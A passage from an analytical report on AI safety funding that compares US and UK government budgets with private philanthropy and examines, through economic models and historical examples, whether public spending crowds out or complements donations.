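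Congress had not finished its appropriations by October 1, so a continuing resolution is keeping government funding at 2026 levels until December 11. This means there is no extra government money for now. The resolution covers 72 days, about a fifth of the year, which gives CAISI roughly $2m at a rate of $10m a year. Because the resolution extends the appropriation but not the loan, the centre's funding has fallen by a third from the 2026 rate of $15m, unless NIST has made up the difference from elsewhere.

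In early December, the two parties had still not agreed on overall spending for the year. The White House was at least preparing for another stopgap, since it had sent Congress a list of exemptions it wanted included (Defense Daily, *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*). A stopgap that runs into 2027 would leave the decision to a different Congress. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and many of them have promised closer oversight of AI companies. That may help CAISI, but it doesn't commit them to funding it, and President Trump must still sign whatever they pass.

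Delay also makes a funding increase harder to spend. If a law giving CAISI $15m took effect on March 1, 2027, the centre would already have spent about $4m at the old rate in the first five months of the fiscal year, leaving $11m for the remaining seven. To use it all by the end of September, it would have to spend at almost $19m a year, nearly double its earlier rate. It could sign contracts or buy computing time fairly quickly, but hiring specialists takes longer, and few would leave a company for a post whose funding might fall again in October.

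CAISI may not spend all the money Congress appropriates, and in earlier years it may well have spent less than Congress allowed. The $10m for 2026 was a maximum, and the centre has lost staff and two directors this year. The figures from FedScoop, Transformer and the Institute for Progress cover the money provided to CAISI but not what it spent.

The table follows CAISI's money by year and splits the loan evenly between two years. Dashes mark missing figures.

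| Fiscal year | Requested | Authorized | Appropriated | From the loan | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | None | $10m | None | – |
| 2025 | – | None | $10m | $5m | – |
| 2026 | – | None | Up to $10m | $5m | – |
| 2027, as of early December 2026 | $27m | None ($20m in the House bill) | Stopgap at a rate of $10m a year (up to $15m in the House committee's bill) | None | – |

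## How much private donors give and how that has changed

Private giving to AI safety has grown much faster than government spending on it. Coefficient Giving, the largest donor, committed $168m in 2024 and $351m in 2025. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organization is on track for more than $1bn in 2026. Other donors give far less, and several publish totals that combine AI with other causes.

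### What each funder gives

The table uses funders' own figures where they exist. The rest come from Manifund and from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a post on the forum LessWrong that counts grants in public databases up to the end of 2024. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Funder | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | – | $46m | $168m | $351m | Over $1bn |
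| Survival and Flourishing Fund | – | $30m | $13m | $29m | $20m–$40m |
| Longview Philanthropy | – | – | Under $30m | Over $60m | $350m |
| Long-Term Future Fund | – | $4m | $4m | – | – |
| Schmidt Sciences | – | – | – | $10m | $20m |
| Future of Life Institute | – | – | $5m | – | – |
| OpenAI Foundation | – | – | – | None | $250m |
| FTX Future Fund | $32m | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed |

Coefficient's apparent leap between 2023 and 2024 is mostly a change of method. The $46m for 2023 is the LessWrong author's count of grants in Coefficient's public database. The same method gives $64m for 2024, a rise of 38%. Coefficient's own total for 2024 is 2.6 times as large as that count. One reason is that the database generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna that supplies most of Coefficient's funds. Berger (2025), Coefficient's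 chief executive, writes in the annual review *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that those other donors supplied about 15% of the money Coefficient raised or directed that year. If they supplied the same share of its AI money, they account for $25m of the $104m gap between the two 2024 totals. Much of the rest probably comes from different definitions, since Coefficient includes security work and fieldbuilding (training and career support for newcomers), while the LessWrong count includes only research on risks from advanced AI.

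Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives a third, still narrower figure for 2024. It counts only technical AI safety grants, which rose from $46m in 2024 to $157m in 2025. The $46m matches the database count for 2023 only by coincidence. The LessWrong post also gives a figure of $336m for Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, but this is a total over several years.

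There is no good figure for Coefficient's AI safety giving in 2022. Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* reports that it recommended over $650m in grants across all causes that year. AI safety had received about 12% of its giving over the years, which would make the 2022 figure $78m. But the same calculation for 2023 gives $90m, based on the total of more than $750m that Berger (2024) reported in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, and that is nearly twice what the database shows.

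The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on the advice of a panel. It expected to give out $34.9m after its 2025 round, according to its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) classes about $29m of the grants as AI. Manifund's figure of $35m for the same year therefore seems to cover the whole round, and its range for 2026 also covers all causes.

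Longview mainly advises wealthy donors, so its figures show money it has directed rather than its own money. The figures also cover risks other than AI; *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* describes Longview's work on nuclear risk alongside AI. Manifund extrapolated the $350m for 2026 by doubling the rise in Longview's running total during the first half of the year, from $89m to $266m. That estimate will be too high if a few large gifts came early. Longview's private Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, but Longview offers the fund's spending report only to potential donors of more than $100,000, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*.

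The Long-Term Future Fund's median AI safety grant is $25,000, compared with $257,000 at Open Philanthropy. The fund granted $6.7m across all causes in 2023 and received $3.1m from Open Philanthropy that year, so adding the two funders' totals counts some money twice. Manifund recently estimated that the fund gives about $3m a year, but the fund has not published a payout report for a long time. The Schmidt Sciences figure covers a safety research programme but not the foundation's larger AI portfolio, much of which goes to beneficial uses of AI or to faster progress.

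The Future of Life Institute's $5m is an estimate based on the grant programmes it announced in 2024. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post had earlier projected $30m, assuming the institute could get $300m out of a $600m cryptocurrency donation and would spend it over ten years. That projection was part of a table that put total AI safety funding in 2024 at $189m. When the author later checked the grant records, the total came to $111m, so the $189m figure is out of date.

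These totals leave out grants for using AI. The McGovern Foundation made 149 AI grants in 2025, for purposes such as farming advice and humanitarian medicine, according to Devex's *McGovern Foundation's AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs*.

### Pledges, commitments and payments

Private donations, like government funding, pass through stages. A pledge is a promise to give, often with no date or recipient. A commitment is an agreed grant to a particular group. Payment may follow in instalments over several years.

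Coefficient's totals are commitments, which can cover several years of spending. They include a recommended $68m over three years for the research group Epoch AI and more than $70m over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory. If paid in equal yearly amounts, those two grants would provide about $58m of their combined $138m in the first year. Coefficient committed $352m in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025, but recipients may take years to spend it.

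The OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to AI safety in 2025. It has since announced $130m in grants and plans to give away $1bn in 2026 across all its causes, which include life sciences and AI's economic effects. Manifund guesses that $250m of the $1bn will go to AI safety. A narrow count should include only part of that $250m, because the foundation's AI programme extends well beyond the safety of models.

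Pledges by Anthropic's founders and staff could eventually be larger, but they do not belong in an annual total because their value depends on the company's share price and the donors still have to choose when to give and to which causes. If employees pledged shares worth $1bn, directed a fifth to AI safety and paid it out over ten years, that would add $20m a year, about as much as Schmidt Sciences expects to give in 2026. If the shares doubled in value and the donors paid over two years instead, it would add $200m a year. Coefficient Giving is preparing for a wave of new donations but considers it unclear how much will arrive or when.

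### A field with one main funder

Manifund's estimates add up to about $550m for 2025 and $1.8bn for 2026. Coefficient's share falls from 72% to 56%, mostly because Longview and the OpenAI Foundation are expected to give large sums. Its share will fall less if those guesses prove too high. The money is also concentrated among a few recipients. Coefficient recently approved $160m for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That grant and the awards to Redwood and Epoch total about $300m.

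When one donor supplies most of the money, its internal problems affect the whole field. Berger judged that Coefficient Giving had spent too slowly on technical safety in 2024, which he attributed to difficulty hiring senior staff and disappointment with the results of earlier grants. Coefficient's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says the organisation was glad that another donor, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had been supporting such work in the meantime.

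The concentration of funding also limits how much a group can accept. Many of Coefficient's leading grantees want only a minority of their budget to come from a single source. If a group wants Good Ventures to supply no more than half its budget, then once it reaches that limit it must raise a dollar elsewhere for each additional dollar it takes from Good Ventures.

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 removed a potential second large funder. Its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, had opened that February and gave about $32m to AI safety by August. A full year at that pace would have come to $64m, more than the $46m the same author counted for Open Philanthropy in 2023. The bankruptcy also forced recipients to return many donations made after August 11.

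Replying to critics in *Linkpost*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Moskovitz later wrote that FTX's arrival had made the field seem to be gaining a variety of funders. He became "quite fixated" on the lack of variety once FTX was gone. One critic, Oliver Habryka, said Open Philanthropy had discouraged his efforts to build grant programmes that could attract other donors. Moskovitz regretted the lost time and accepted much of the responsibility. If Habryka is right, a dominant donor can deter other private donors much as a government might.

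In June 2024, Good Ventures announced a smaller withdrawal, from several areas that together made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. It cited limited leadership time in a statement on its website and hoped that other donors would take over some of the work. People in the forum discussion said the affected areas included research on digital minds (whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally). Moskovitz worried that such research would make people associate AI safety with machine consciousness, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways.

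Other donors replaced some of the money. *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, another forum thread, includes an account from the research group Rethink Priorities. The Navigation Fund had agreed to support the group's work on insect welfare through 2026. The group had also raised some replacement money for research on digital sentience, but had no long-term commitments. The writer thought the group had lost significant funding for this research, but called that estimate speculative. By October 2025, Good Ventures was again willing to consider grants on digital minds. Neither its decision to leave nor its return had any evident connection with government spending.

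### Private and public totals side by side

The next table compares private donors' giving with funding from the British and American governments, which provide most of the public money with published figures. The ranges are rough because the sources use different definitions and leave gaps.

| Year | Donors, narrow count | Governments, narrow count | Donors, wide count | Governments, wide count |
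|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | At least $32m | – | – | – |
| 2023 | $75m–$155m | $65m–$75m | – | – |
| 2024 | $90m–$225m | $75m–$105m | $120m–$255m | – |
| 2025 | $390m–$550m | $100m–$125m | $460m–$620m | – |
| 2026 | $1.0bn–$1.5bn | $90m–$275m | $1.2bn–$1.9bn | $135m–$715m |

The low end of the range for private donors comes from grant records or funders' own AI totals. For 2024 it is the LessWrong total minus money from government and AI companies, and for 2026 it covers only Coefficient. The high end adds estimates for other funders, including money Longview may have directed to other risks. For 2023 it also assumes that the count of Coefficient's database missed the same proportion as in 2024. The wide count adds Coefficient's biosecurity grants, which were $30m in 2024, $65m in 2025 and more than $150m so far in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation is included only in the wide count because its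 programme is broad.

The low estimate of government funding includes only AISI, with its first £100m spread evenly over two years, and CAISI. The high estimate adds CAISI's loan, ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme (assumed to be spread over four years from 2024) and a National Science Foundation programme. That programme offered $20m for safety research over 2023 and 2024. Open Philanthropy paid $5m of this, so the government's share was about $7.5m a year. All sterling amounts are converted at CNA's October 2026 exchange rate.

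The high end for 2026 includes everything Britain announced in October, which is far too high because AISI will probably spend most of its extra £120m after that year. The wide count also includes NIST's other AI work. Earlier years have no wide government total because most of its items were new in the October Budget.

Donors and governments may have spent similar amounts in 2023. By 2025 donors were giving three to five times as much as governments on the narrow count, and in 2026 they are giving at least three and a half times as much, even with the generous treatment of Britain's announcement. On the wide count, donors could be giving less than twice the government total. Coefficient's $160m for Resolution is worth almost exactly as much as AISI's extra £120m.

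The comparison sets donors' commitments, which can be paid over several years, against mostly annual government budgets. If Coefficient paid its $1bn evenly over three years, it would pay about $333m in the first year, still more than the highest narrow estimate for governments. It would also be paying out grants from earlier years.

The table may still understate private giving in 2024. Coefficient Giving estimated that climate philanthropy in 2023 ($9bn to $15bn) was about 20 times philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450m to $750m for AI safety and security, at least twice the top of the narrow range. The estimate may include policy work and donors missing from the other counts, but it is hard to use without a breakdown.

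Very little of the government money reaches the groups that donors fund. AISI's two main grant programmes total £13.5m, or about $18m. Its Alignment Project is worth at most $29m, excluding OpenAI's contribution, and a year of ARIA's programme might add $20m. Even if all of this had been government money paid out in 2025, the total would have been $67m, less than a fifth of what Coefficient committed that year. Most of AISI's remaining budget, and most of CAISI's, pays for work inside government.

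### Whether donors pulled back

Total private giving rose after governments began to spend, though a few individual series fell. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's AI grants dropped from about $30m in 2023 to $13m in 2024, as AISI was expanding. They recovered to $29m in 2025 while public budgets were still growing, so lasting crowding out is an unlikely explanation for the drop.

Funders also attribute changes in their spending to factors other than public money. Berger blamed hiring and disappointing results for the slow spending of 2024. Coefficient Giving said it increased spending in 2025 because more capable models had made safety experiments more productive, and a lack of money and talent was now the main obstacle. Its reasons for 2026 were that powerful AI may arrive sooner than it had expected and that organisations need time to grow before new donors appear.

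Coefficient discusses government budgets in fields other than AI safety. Its letter on 2025 lists cuts in government development aid among the reasons it was finding better opportunities to give, and Berger described efforts to keep a grantee's work going after turmoil at the American aid agency USAID halted it. He also names neglect by others as one of three tests for choosing a cause, so a large enough rise in public spending on AI safety should make the field less attractive to Coefficient. Its reviews do not mention such an effect. Since Coefficient discusses public money elsewhere, this omission suggests that public spending has not yet been large enough to change its plans, although annual reviews are partly written to attract donors and may leave out awkward considerations.

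Other donors and commentators have cited weak government action as a reason to give. Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* argued that governments were under-resourced and that philanthropists must step in. Its author had been seconded to the British government to work on AI policy in 2024, after AISI opened. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) suggested that the Trump administration's rollback of AI rules had raised the stakes for donor-funded watchdogs. Both arguments would weaken if governments spent and regulated more, so government action could still crowd out private donations later.

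Donors could also have kept giving but moved away from the work governments took up. In 2024 Coefficient spent roughly $25m, about half of its technical safety spending, on better tests of what AI agents can do, even though testing models was the new government institutes' main work. The British and American governments now use some of those tests. This is only weak evidence that donors did not move away from testing early on, because Coefficient may have planned the grants before it knew what the institutes would do. Its later totals do not separate testing from other technical work.

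None of this shows that public money encouraged donations, because alarm about AI increases both. A striking new model can lead ministers to enlarge a testing institute and donors to approve more grants in the same month, without either group reacting to the other. Donations also depend on donors' wealth. Coefficient changed its plans in 2022 because the stock market fell, and it now expects the AI boom to produce new donors.

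Estimates of private giving are too imprecise to show what donors would have given without public spending. On the narrow count, British and American government spending grew from almost nothing in 2022 to roughly $100m a year before the October announcement. If every public dollar had displaced a dollar of donations, donors would otherwise be giving about $100m more in 2026. The estimates of their giving that year span a range of $500m, so even complete crowding out would be undetectable.

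Grant records sorted by type of work would allow a better test. If donors cut back on model testing after AISI opened but not on theoretical alignment research, which governments were slower to fund, that would suggest crowding out. But Coefficient gives so much of the total that one change in its staff or strategy could produce the same pattern.

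## The view that public money will displace donations

Governments could outspend AI safety donors without straining their budgets. AISI's four-year plan of £240m was about 0.4% of DSIT's planned research spending. At 5% of that spending, AISI would have roughly £730m a year, or almost $1bn, close to what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. People who hold the displacement view expect an increase of that kind once governments take the risk seriously. A donation that was vital when nobody else would pay would then be a small addition to a large public programme, and the donor could do more good in a field that governments still ignore.

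The reasoning comes from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the uses of money and careers that do the most good. Its members tend to favour neglected problems, those that attract few resources. Oesterheld (2020) gives the standard justification: if society already invests a lot in a cause, others have taken up the most promising interventions and only less effective ones remain. That investment includes public money, so a large government programme counts against a cause in the same way as a large foundation's funding does.

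Todd, in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, applied similar reasoning to AI safety. He expected new private donors to help cover the most pressing gaps within a couple of years, which could make early gifts especially valuable. Extending his argument to governments requires assuming that public budgets will grow a lot and that governments will fund roughly what donors would have funded.

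### Donors who pay the tax themselves

In the early 1980s, economists worked out a more extreme possibility, in which donors reduce their giving by exactly as much as the government contributes, so public spending adds nothing to a cause. Warr reached this result for aid to the poor in *Pareto optimal redistribution and private charity* (1982).

Suppose two donors each give £10m to model testing. The government then taxes each of them £3m and spends the £6m on the same tests. If both donors cut their gifts to £7m, the tests still receive £20m and each donor has as much left for other purposes as before, so neither has a reason to give a different amount. Roberts (1984), in *A Positive Model of Private Charity and Public Transfers*, proved this by comparing a donor's options before and after the tax. If the other donor's private spending stays the same, a donor can still afford every combination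 of private spending and total charity that she could afford before the tax, so she chooses the same one.

This is called the neutrality result. Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution*, proved a version for the redistribution of income between donors instead of government spending. If the state takes £2m from one of two donors and gives it to the other, the first donates £2m less and the second £2m more, so the total stays the same even if they have quite different tastes. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, used a more general model to show that small transfers among donors don't affect the total, but larger ones change who gives and therefore how much the cause receives.

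The result holds only if donors care only about the total, not who provides it. The government must also buy the same thing as the donors. Warr noted that his proof does not extend directly to cases where people give to two or more public goods. The tax must also fall on people who already give and not exceed anyone's gift. If the government in the example took £12m from each donor, they could cut their gifts no further than zero, and the tests would receive £24m.

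AI safety clearly fails the last condition. British taxpayers fund AISI, but very few of them have ever given money to AI safety, and the largest donors are American. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of this research, stress that neutrality fails whenever non-donors are involved, because they cannot offset a tax by giving less. Andreoni and Bergstrom (1996), in *Do government subsidies increase the private supply of public goods?*, warn that this is more than a technicality, because it allows a government to raise the supply of a public good far above what donors would provide. Public money for AI safety should therefore add something to the total, though how much depends on how donors respond to it.

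### When somebody else pays the tax

Take a donor with a budget *w*. She gives *g* to AI safety and the rest, *w* − *g*, to other causes. The government spends *G* on safety, and she pays none of it. She puts a weight of *a* on other causes and 1 − *a* on safety. Returns are logarithmic in both, which means that each doubling of spending does the same amount of additional good. She chooses *g* to maximise

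*a* ln(*w* − *g*) + (1 − *a*) ln(*g* + *G*).

At the best choice, moving one more unit between safety and other causes gains nothing, so the marginal values are equal:

*a* / (*w* − *g*) = (1 − *a*) / (*g* + *G*).

Multiplying out gives *a*(*g* + *G*) = (1 − *a*)(*w* − *g*), and solving for the gift gives

*g* = (1 − *a*)*w* − *aG*.

Each unit of government spending therefore reduces the gift by *a*, until the gift reaches zero. The figures below are for a budget of 1,000 and *a* = 0.9.

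| Government spending | Donor's gift | Total for safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 55 | 105 |
| 100 | 10 | 110 |
| 111 | 0 | 111 |
| 200 | 0 | 200 |

When the government spends 50 on safety, total safety funding rises by only 5, even though the donor has paid no tax. She treats the 50 as an addition to her own budget of 1,000 and wants a tenth of the combined 1,050, or 105, to go to safety. Since the government has already supplied 50, she gives 55 instead of 100 and moves the remaining 45 to other causes. Once the government spends more than about 111, she gives nothing to safety, and each further unit of public money raises the total by a full unit.

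Who pays the tax makes surprisingly little difference to how far a donor cuts her gift. *Public Goods*, a set of lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, derives a general formula for the cut when she pays a share *s* of the public spending. With logarithmic returns, she cuts her gift by *a* + (1 − *a*)*s* for each unit of public spending. The cut is 1 if she pays for all of it, which is the neutrality result, and *a*, or 0.9 in the example, if she pays for none.

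How much a donor cuts back when the government spends more depends on *a*, which roughly measures how much the donor cares about other causes. A donor with *a* = 0.5 and the same budget gives 500 when the government spends nothing and 475 when it spends 50, so the total rises by half of the public money. A donor who cares only about AI safety gives her whole budget whatever the government does. Coefficient had historically devoted about 12% of its giving to AI safety, which would put its *a* near 0.88, though its recent growth in AI grants suggests a lower figure now. Donors to Longview's Frontier AI Fund can switch to other causes, such as malaria nets, even though the fund itself can't.

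The formula also assumes a single donor. If there are *n* identical donors and each takes the others' gifts as given, their total giving falls by *na* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*a*) per unit of public money. With *a* = 0.9, giving falls by 90% of what the government spends if there is one donor, 95% if there are two and 99% if there are ten, because each donor also relies on the others. AI safety is closer to the single-donor case, since one funder provides more than half of the money.

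### Giving for its own sake

These models leave out the enjoyment people get from giving. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, called this a "warm glow" and listed social pressure, guilt and sympathy as other motives. A donor with such motives does not see government spending as equivalent to her own gift, so she cuts her gift by less than the neutrality result predicts.

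To see how much this can matter, split the weight of 0.1 on safety in the earlier example equally between the total and the donor's own gift. She then maximises

0.9 ln(*w* − *g*) + 0.05 ln(*g* + *G*) + 0.05 ln(*g*).

The donor still gives 100 when the government spends nothing. When it spends 50, she gives about 83, compared with 55 before, and the total rises to 133. Crowding out falls from 90% of the public money to about 35%. Studies of other charities mostly find that crowding out is incomplete, as warm-glow giving would predict.

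In *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (1988), Andreoni had already shown a more basic problem with pure altruism: if people cared only about the total given, the fraction who give would shrink towards zero as the population grew. In reality, millions of people give to charity. But AI safety looks more like the model than most causes do, because a few very rich people provide nearly all the money and almost everybody else gives nothing.

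The largest funders also employ staff to compare causes by how much good a grant does. Coefficient considers whether others are neglecting a cause, roughly as a pure altruist would. Warm glow probably explains small donors' giving better than large donors', so it gives most of the money only limited protection from displacement.

Warm glow also doesn't preserve the value of the gifts. The donor keeps giving partly because she enjoys it, but in the last example safety spending has risen by a third, so with logarithmic returns another unit does a quarter less good than before.

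### When governments buy something different

A better objection in the case of AI safety is that public and private money often pay for different things. Chung (2024), in *Differentiated Public Goods*, uses this to explain why government spending on public goods does not crowd out donations dollar for dollar. In his model, citizens want different public goods, so a government programme may do little for what a particular donor cares about. For instance, someone who funds independent criticism of government AI policy has no reason to stop when AISI hires more testers.

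With a substitution rate of *r*, the gift becomes *g* = (1 − *a*)*w* − *arG*. If *r* is 0.5 and the government spends 50, the donor in the original example gives 77.5 instead of 55.

The effect of Britain's extra £120m (about $161m) for AISI on Coefficient's grants depends heavily on this rate. If Coefficient still had an *a* of 0.88 and all the new money replaced work it would otherwise fund, the formula predicts that it would cut its grants by about $142m over the period. If only 8% of the money replaced such work, the same as the share of AISI's early funding that went to its two main grant programmes, the cut would be about $11m. The true rate is probably between 8% and 100%, since AISI's own staff also run some tests that outside groups could have run.

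Some evidence suggests that funders do not regard all money as interchangeable. Coefficient Giving estimates that the gifts it recommends to outside donors are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving is seeking donors, and its estimate compares only private givers, but the estimate is still hard to reconcile with a model in which a dollar does the same good whoever gives it.

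When a government takes over work that donors fund, the donors can also move to related work. As public relief grew in the 1930s, the New York Association for Improving the Condition of the Poor transferred many families to public relief departments and saw a chance to expand its health work. Roberts treats this as displacement, and donations to the association did fall. But the change was also a sensible response to the government paying for relief. An AI safety donor could similarly leave standard model tests to AISI and fund research that AISI does not do.

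### Donations that stay the same but achieve less

The displacement view can hold even if donors do not react to public funding. If funders support the best projects first, public money leaves less valuable ones for the next donation. This argument from diminishing returns is closer than the neutrality result to what effective altruists usually mean by neglectedness.

In the original example, suppose the donor keeps giving 100 after the government spends 50. Safety then receives 150, and with logarithmic returns the marginal value of another unit falls by a third. Her last unit would do 50% more good in her other causes. If she instead cuts her gift to 55, total spending is 105 and the marginal value falls by only about 5%. The more money donors withdraw, the less marginal value falls, so the remaining donors have better opportunities.

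At today's budgets, government funding has only a small effect on the value of private donations. If AI safety receives about $1.2bn a year, towards the lower end of the narrow estimates for 2026, AISI spending all of its extra $161m in one year would reduce the marginal value of a donation by about 12%. The displacement view depends on far larger programmes. A government that added $10.8bn a year would increase total spending tenfold and reduce the marginal value of a donation by 90%.

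These percentages rest on the assumption that returns are logarithmic, which may be wrong. A tenfold increase in spending would reduce marginal value by 68% if marginal value were inversely proportional to the square root of spending, and by 99% if it were inversely proportional to the square. Oesterheld warns that it is hard to infer the value of investing more in a cause from the amount already invested, and that people tend to rely on that amount because it is easier to measure.

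The assumption that funders take the best projects first is also doubtful when one funder is a government. Suppose there are 40 possible tests and donors plan to fund the ten most useful. If the government picked three of the 40 at random, it would on average take fewer than one of the donors' ten. Ministers don't choose at random, but they may care more about national security or their own departments than about the risks that worry donors most. Public spending lowers the value of a donation less when the government's choices overlap less with those of donors.

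Returns can also rise for a time as spending grows. A system for reporting AI accidents may be of little use until most developers take part, so the first million spent on it could do less good than the fifth. Returns can also change at every level of spending. In 2025, for example, Coefficient found that more capable models had made safety experiments more productive. Spending on safety and the marginal value of a donation can therefore grow together, which would not be apparent from simply comparing budgets.

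Small donors face a different choice from large ones. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, someone whose gift is too small to change the marginal value of any cause should give everything to the best one. Suppose a pound does 12 units of good in AI safety and 10 in the next-best cause. If public spending lowers the AI safety figure to 11, a small donor should change nothing, but if it lowers the figure to 9, she should move her whole gift to the other cause. Public spending could therefore displace very few small donors for years and then displace many quite suddenly, although in practice they would disagree about when the ranking had changed.

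### Competition for researchers

Public money can also displace donations by making research more expensive. Most research spending goes on salaries. Goolsbee (1998) argued in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* that the supply of researchers responds little to pay, so a significant part of any increase in government funding raises wages instead of paying for more research. He found such an effect in American wage data.

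Suppose 100 people are qualified to do safety research and donors employ all of them at £200,000 each, £20m in total. The government then offers another £5m for the same kind of work. The table shows the result under three assumptions about the supply of researchers, if salaries are the only cost and employers bid until they have spent the whole £25m.

| Supply of researchers | Pay | Funded by donors | Funded by government | Total |
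|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 100 | £250,000 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Rises 1% for each 1% rise in pay | £224,000 | 89 | 22 | 112 |
| Unlimited at current pay | £200,000 | 100 | 25 | 125 |

In the first row, donors give as much as before but lose 20 researchers, and the field does no more work even though its recorded funding rises by 25%. This is a particular danger in AI safety because most figures for the field's growth measure money.

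The same thing has happened, to a lesser degree, with private money alone. In 2015, 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, argued that funding for effective altruism was growing faster than the number of people interested in it, creating a shortage of people with the skills to use the money. Coefficient still sees a lack of talent in AI safety.

The length of such a shortage depends on how quickly new people can enter the field. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, argued that subsidising the demand for scientists works only if the education system can supply more of them. *Heart of Darkness*, David and Hall's paper modelling how public and private research funding affect each other, also separates short-run from long-run effects. A new testing institute can recruit within months, but a doctorate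 takes years. AI safety may adjust faster than most sciences because it can recruit people who already work in machine learning, and donors already pay to train them. Donors worried about rising pay could fund more of this training, which would help both public and private employers.

Governments are also unlikely to be driving up pay in AI safety at present. AI companies compete for many of the same people and can pay them more, and donors are committing several times as much as governments. If money is pushing up salaries, most of it comes from companies and the donors themselves. A much larger public programme could change that, particularly if it offered salaries close to industry levels and hired researchers faster than training programmes could produce them.

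## The view that public money makes donations worth more

Many donors think that they and governments play different roles, whereas the displacement view treats both as buying the same thing. A donor can quickly fund an idea that may fail, and a government can pay for it on a large scale once it works. Each then makes the other's money more effective, because the donor lowers the government's risk and the government multiplies the effect of a small early gift.

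In *Philanthropy plays a vital role in de-risking science investment*, Graff Zivin makes this case for American science as a whole. He estimates that philanthropy puts roughly $16bn a year into basic science, equal to 15–20% of federal spending. He argues that donors cannot fund science alone, but that they take more risks and wait longer for results than federal agencies, which can then take over the promising fields. His estimates are exploratory, and they don't measure how often agencies take over afterwards.

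The argument is strongest when a donation and a public budget pay for things that are more useful together. Suppose a new test for dangerous abilities costs a donor £1m and does £100,000 of good for each advanced model it is used on. If a nonprofit with access to five models used it, the test would do £500,000 of good and would not be worth building. If AISI used it on as many models as it has already tested, which is more than 30, the test would do over £3m of good. The donation is worth more when the government can test more models, which is the opposite of what the displacement models predict. But this assumes that AISI would not have built the test itself. If AISI would have built it a year later, the donation only made the test available a year earlier.

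Donors can try to achieve this by starting work that governments later take over, paying into joint programmes, training people and developing methods for public bodies, or campaigning for bigger public budgets.

### Seeding and handover

Andrew Carnegie's library grants are the classic example of a planned handover. Carnegie, a steel magnate, paid for almost 1,700 public library buildings in the United States from the 1880s onwards. A town usually had to provide the site and promise to spend a tenth of the grant on the library every year. A town that received $10,000 on these terms had to spend $1,000 a year, so after ten years it had spent as much as Carnegie. His American grants came to about $41m, so the towns promised a total of around $4m a year.

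Some towns turned the money down because they did not want the tax, and others took it and then spent less than they had promised. The condition secured a minimum budget from most towns, but it did not ensure that the libraries were well run. The economist Alvin Johnson, who visited about 100 of them for the Carnegie Corporation during the First World War, found good buildings with too few books and untrained staff. He advised the corporation to fund the training of librarians instead, and it stopped offering new building grants in 1917.

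The Guggenheim family paid for most of Robert Goddard's rocket research in New Mexico in the 1930s, when the US Army and Navy showed little interest in it. Meanwhile, the German army was funding its own rocket programme on a far larger scale, and after the war the United States brought German engineers over to build its missiles. In 1960 the US government paid $1m to settle a claim that it had used Goddard's patents without permission. The donors had picked the right field, but their money bought much less than it could have because no public programme took up the work in time. Goddard's own secrecy also made it harder for anyone to build on his results.

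AI safety donors can fairly claim to have been early. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, the organisation began funding the field in 2015 and concentrated on building institutions and bringing in experts. Britain announced its taskforce eight years later. How much public spending those grants brought about depends on what ministers would have done without them. If the grants led Britain to set up AISI one year sooner, they added roughly a year of its budget, or £66m at the 2025-26 rate. If ministers were reacting to ChatGPT and would have acted in 2023 anyway, the grants added no public money, though they may have helped the government spend its money better.

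### The National Science Foundation programme

Joint programmes leave a clearer record, since each partner agrees to pay for the same projects. In February 2023 NSF opened a programme with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) and Good Ventures. The call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $10m a year for two years, with about nine projects to be funded each year. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 and larger ones up to $1.5m. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5m grant towards the $20m total, so NSF was to pay $3 for every $1 from the donors.

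NSF decided the awards without giving the donors a vote, and barred the donors' employees from taking part in any proposal. The donors could observe the review process, read anonymous reviews and receive the projects' annual reports. They had influenced the programme earlier, through its subject. In its call for proposals, NSF asked for ways to inspect the internal logic of trained models, for instance, and listed systems that competently pursue unintended goals among the dangers.

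In the first round, NSF gave $10.9m to 11 projects, an average of about $990,000 each. Most dealt with machines that act in the physical world. A Princeton team set out to build a monitor that intervenes when a robot or self-driving car is about to do something unsafe, and a University of Virginia team looked for rare situations that make autonomous vehicles fail. Virginia Tech and Berkeley worked on power systems. Only two projects, one at Harvard and the other at UCLA and the University of Illinois, were clearly about generative AI, the kind that most worries AI safety donors.

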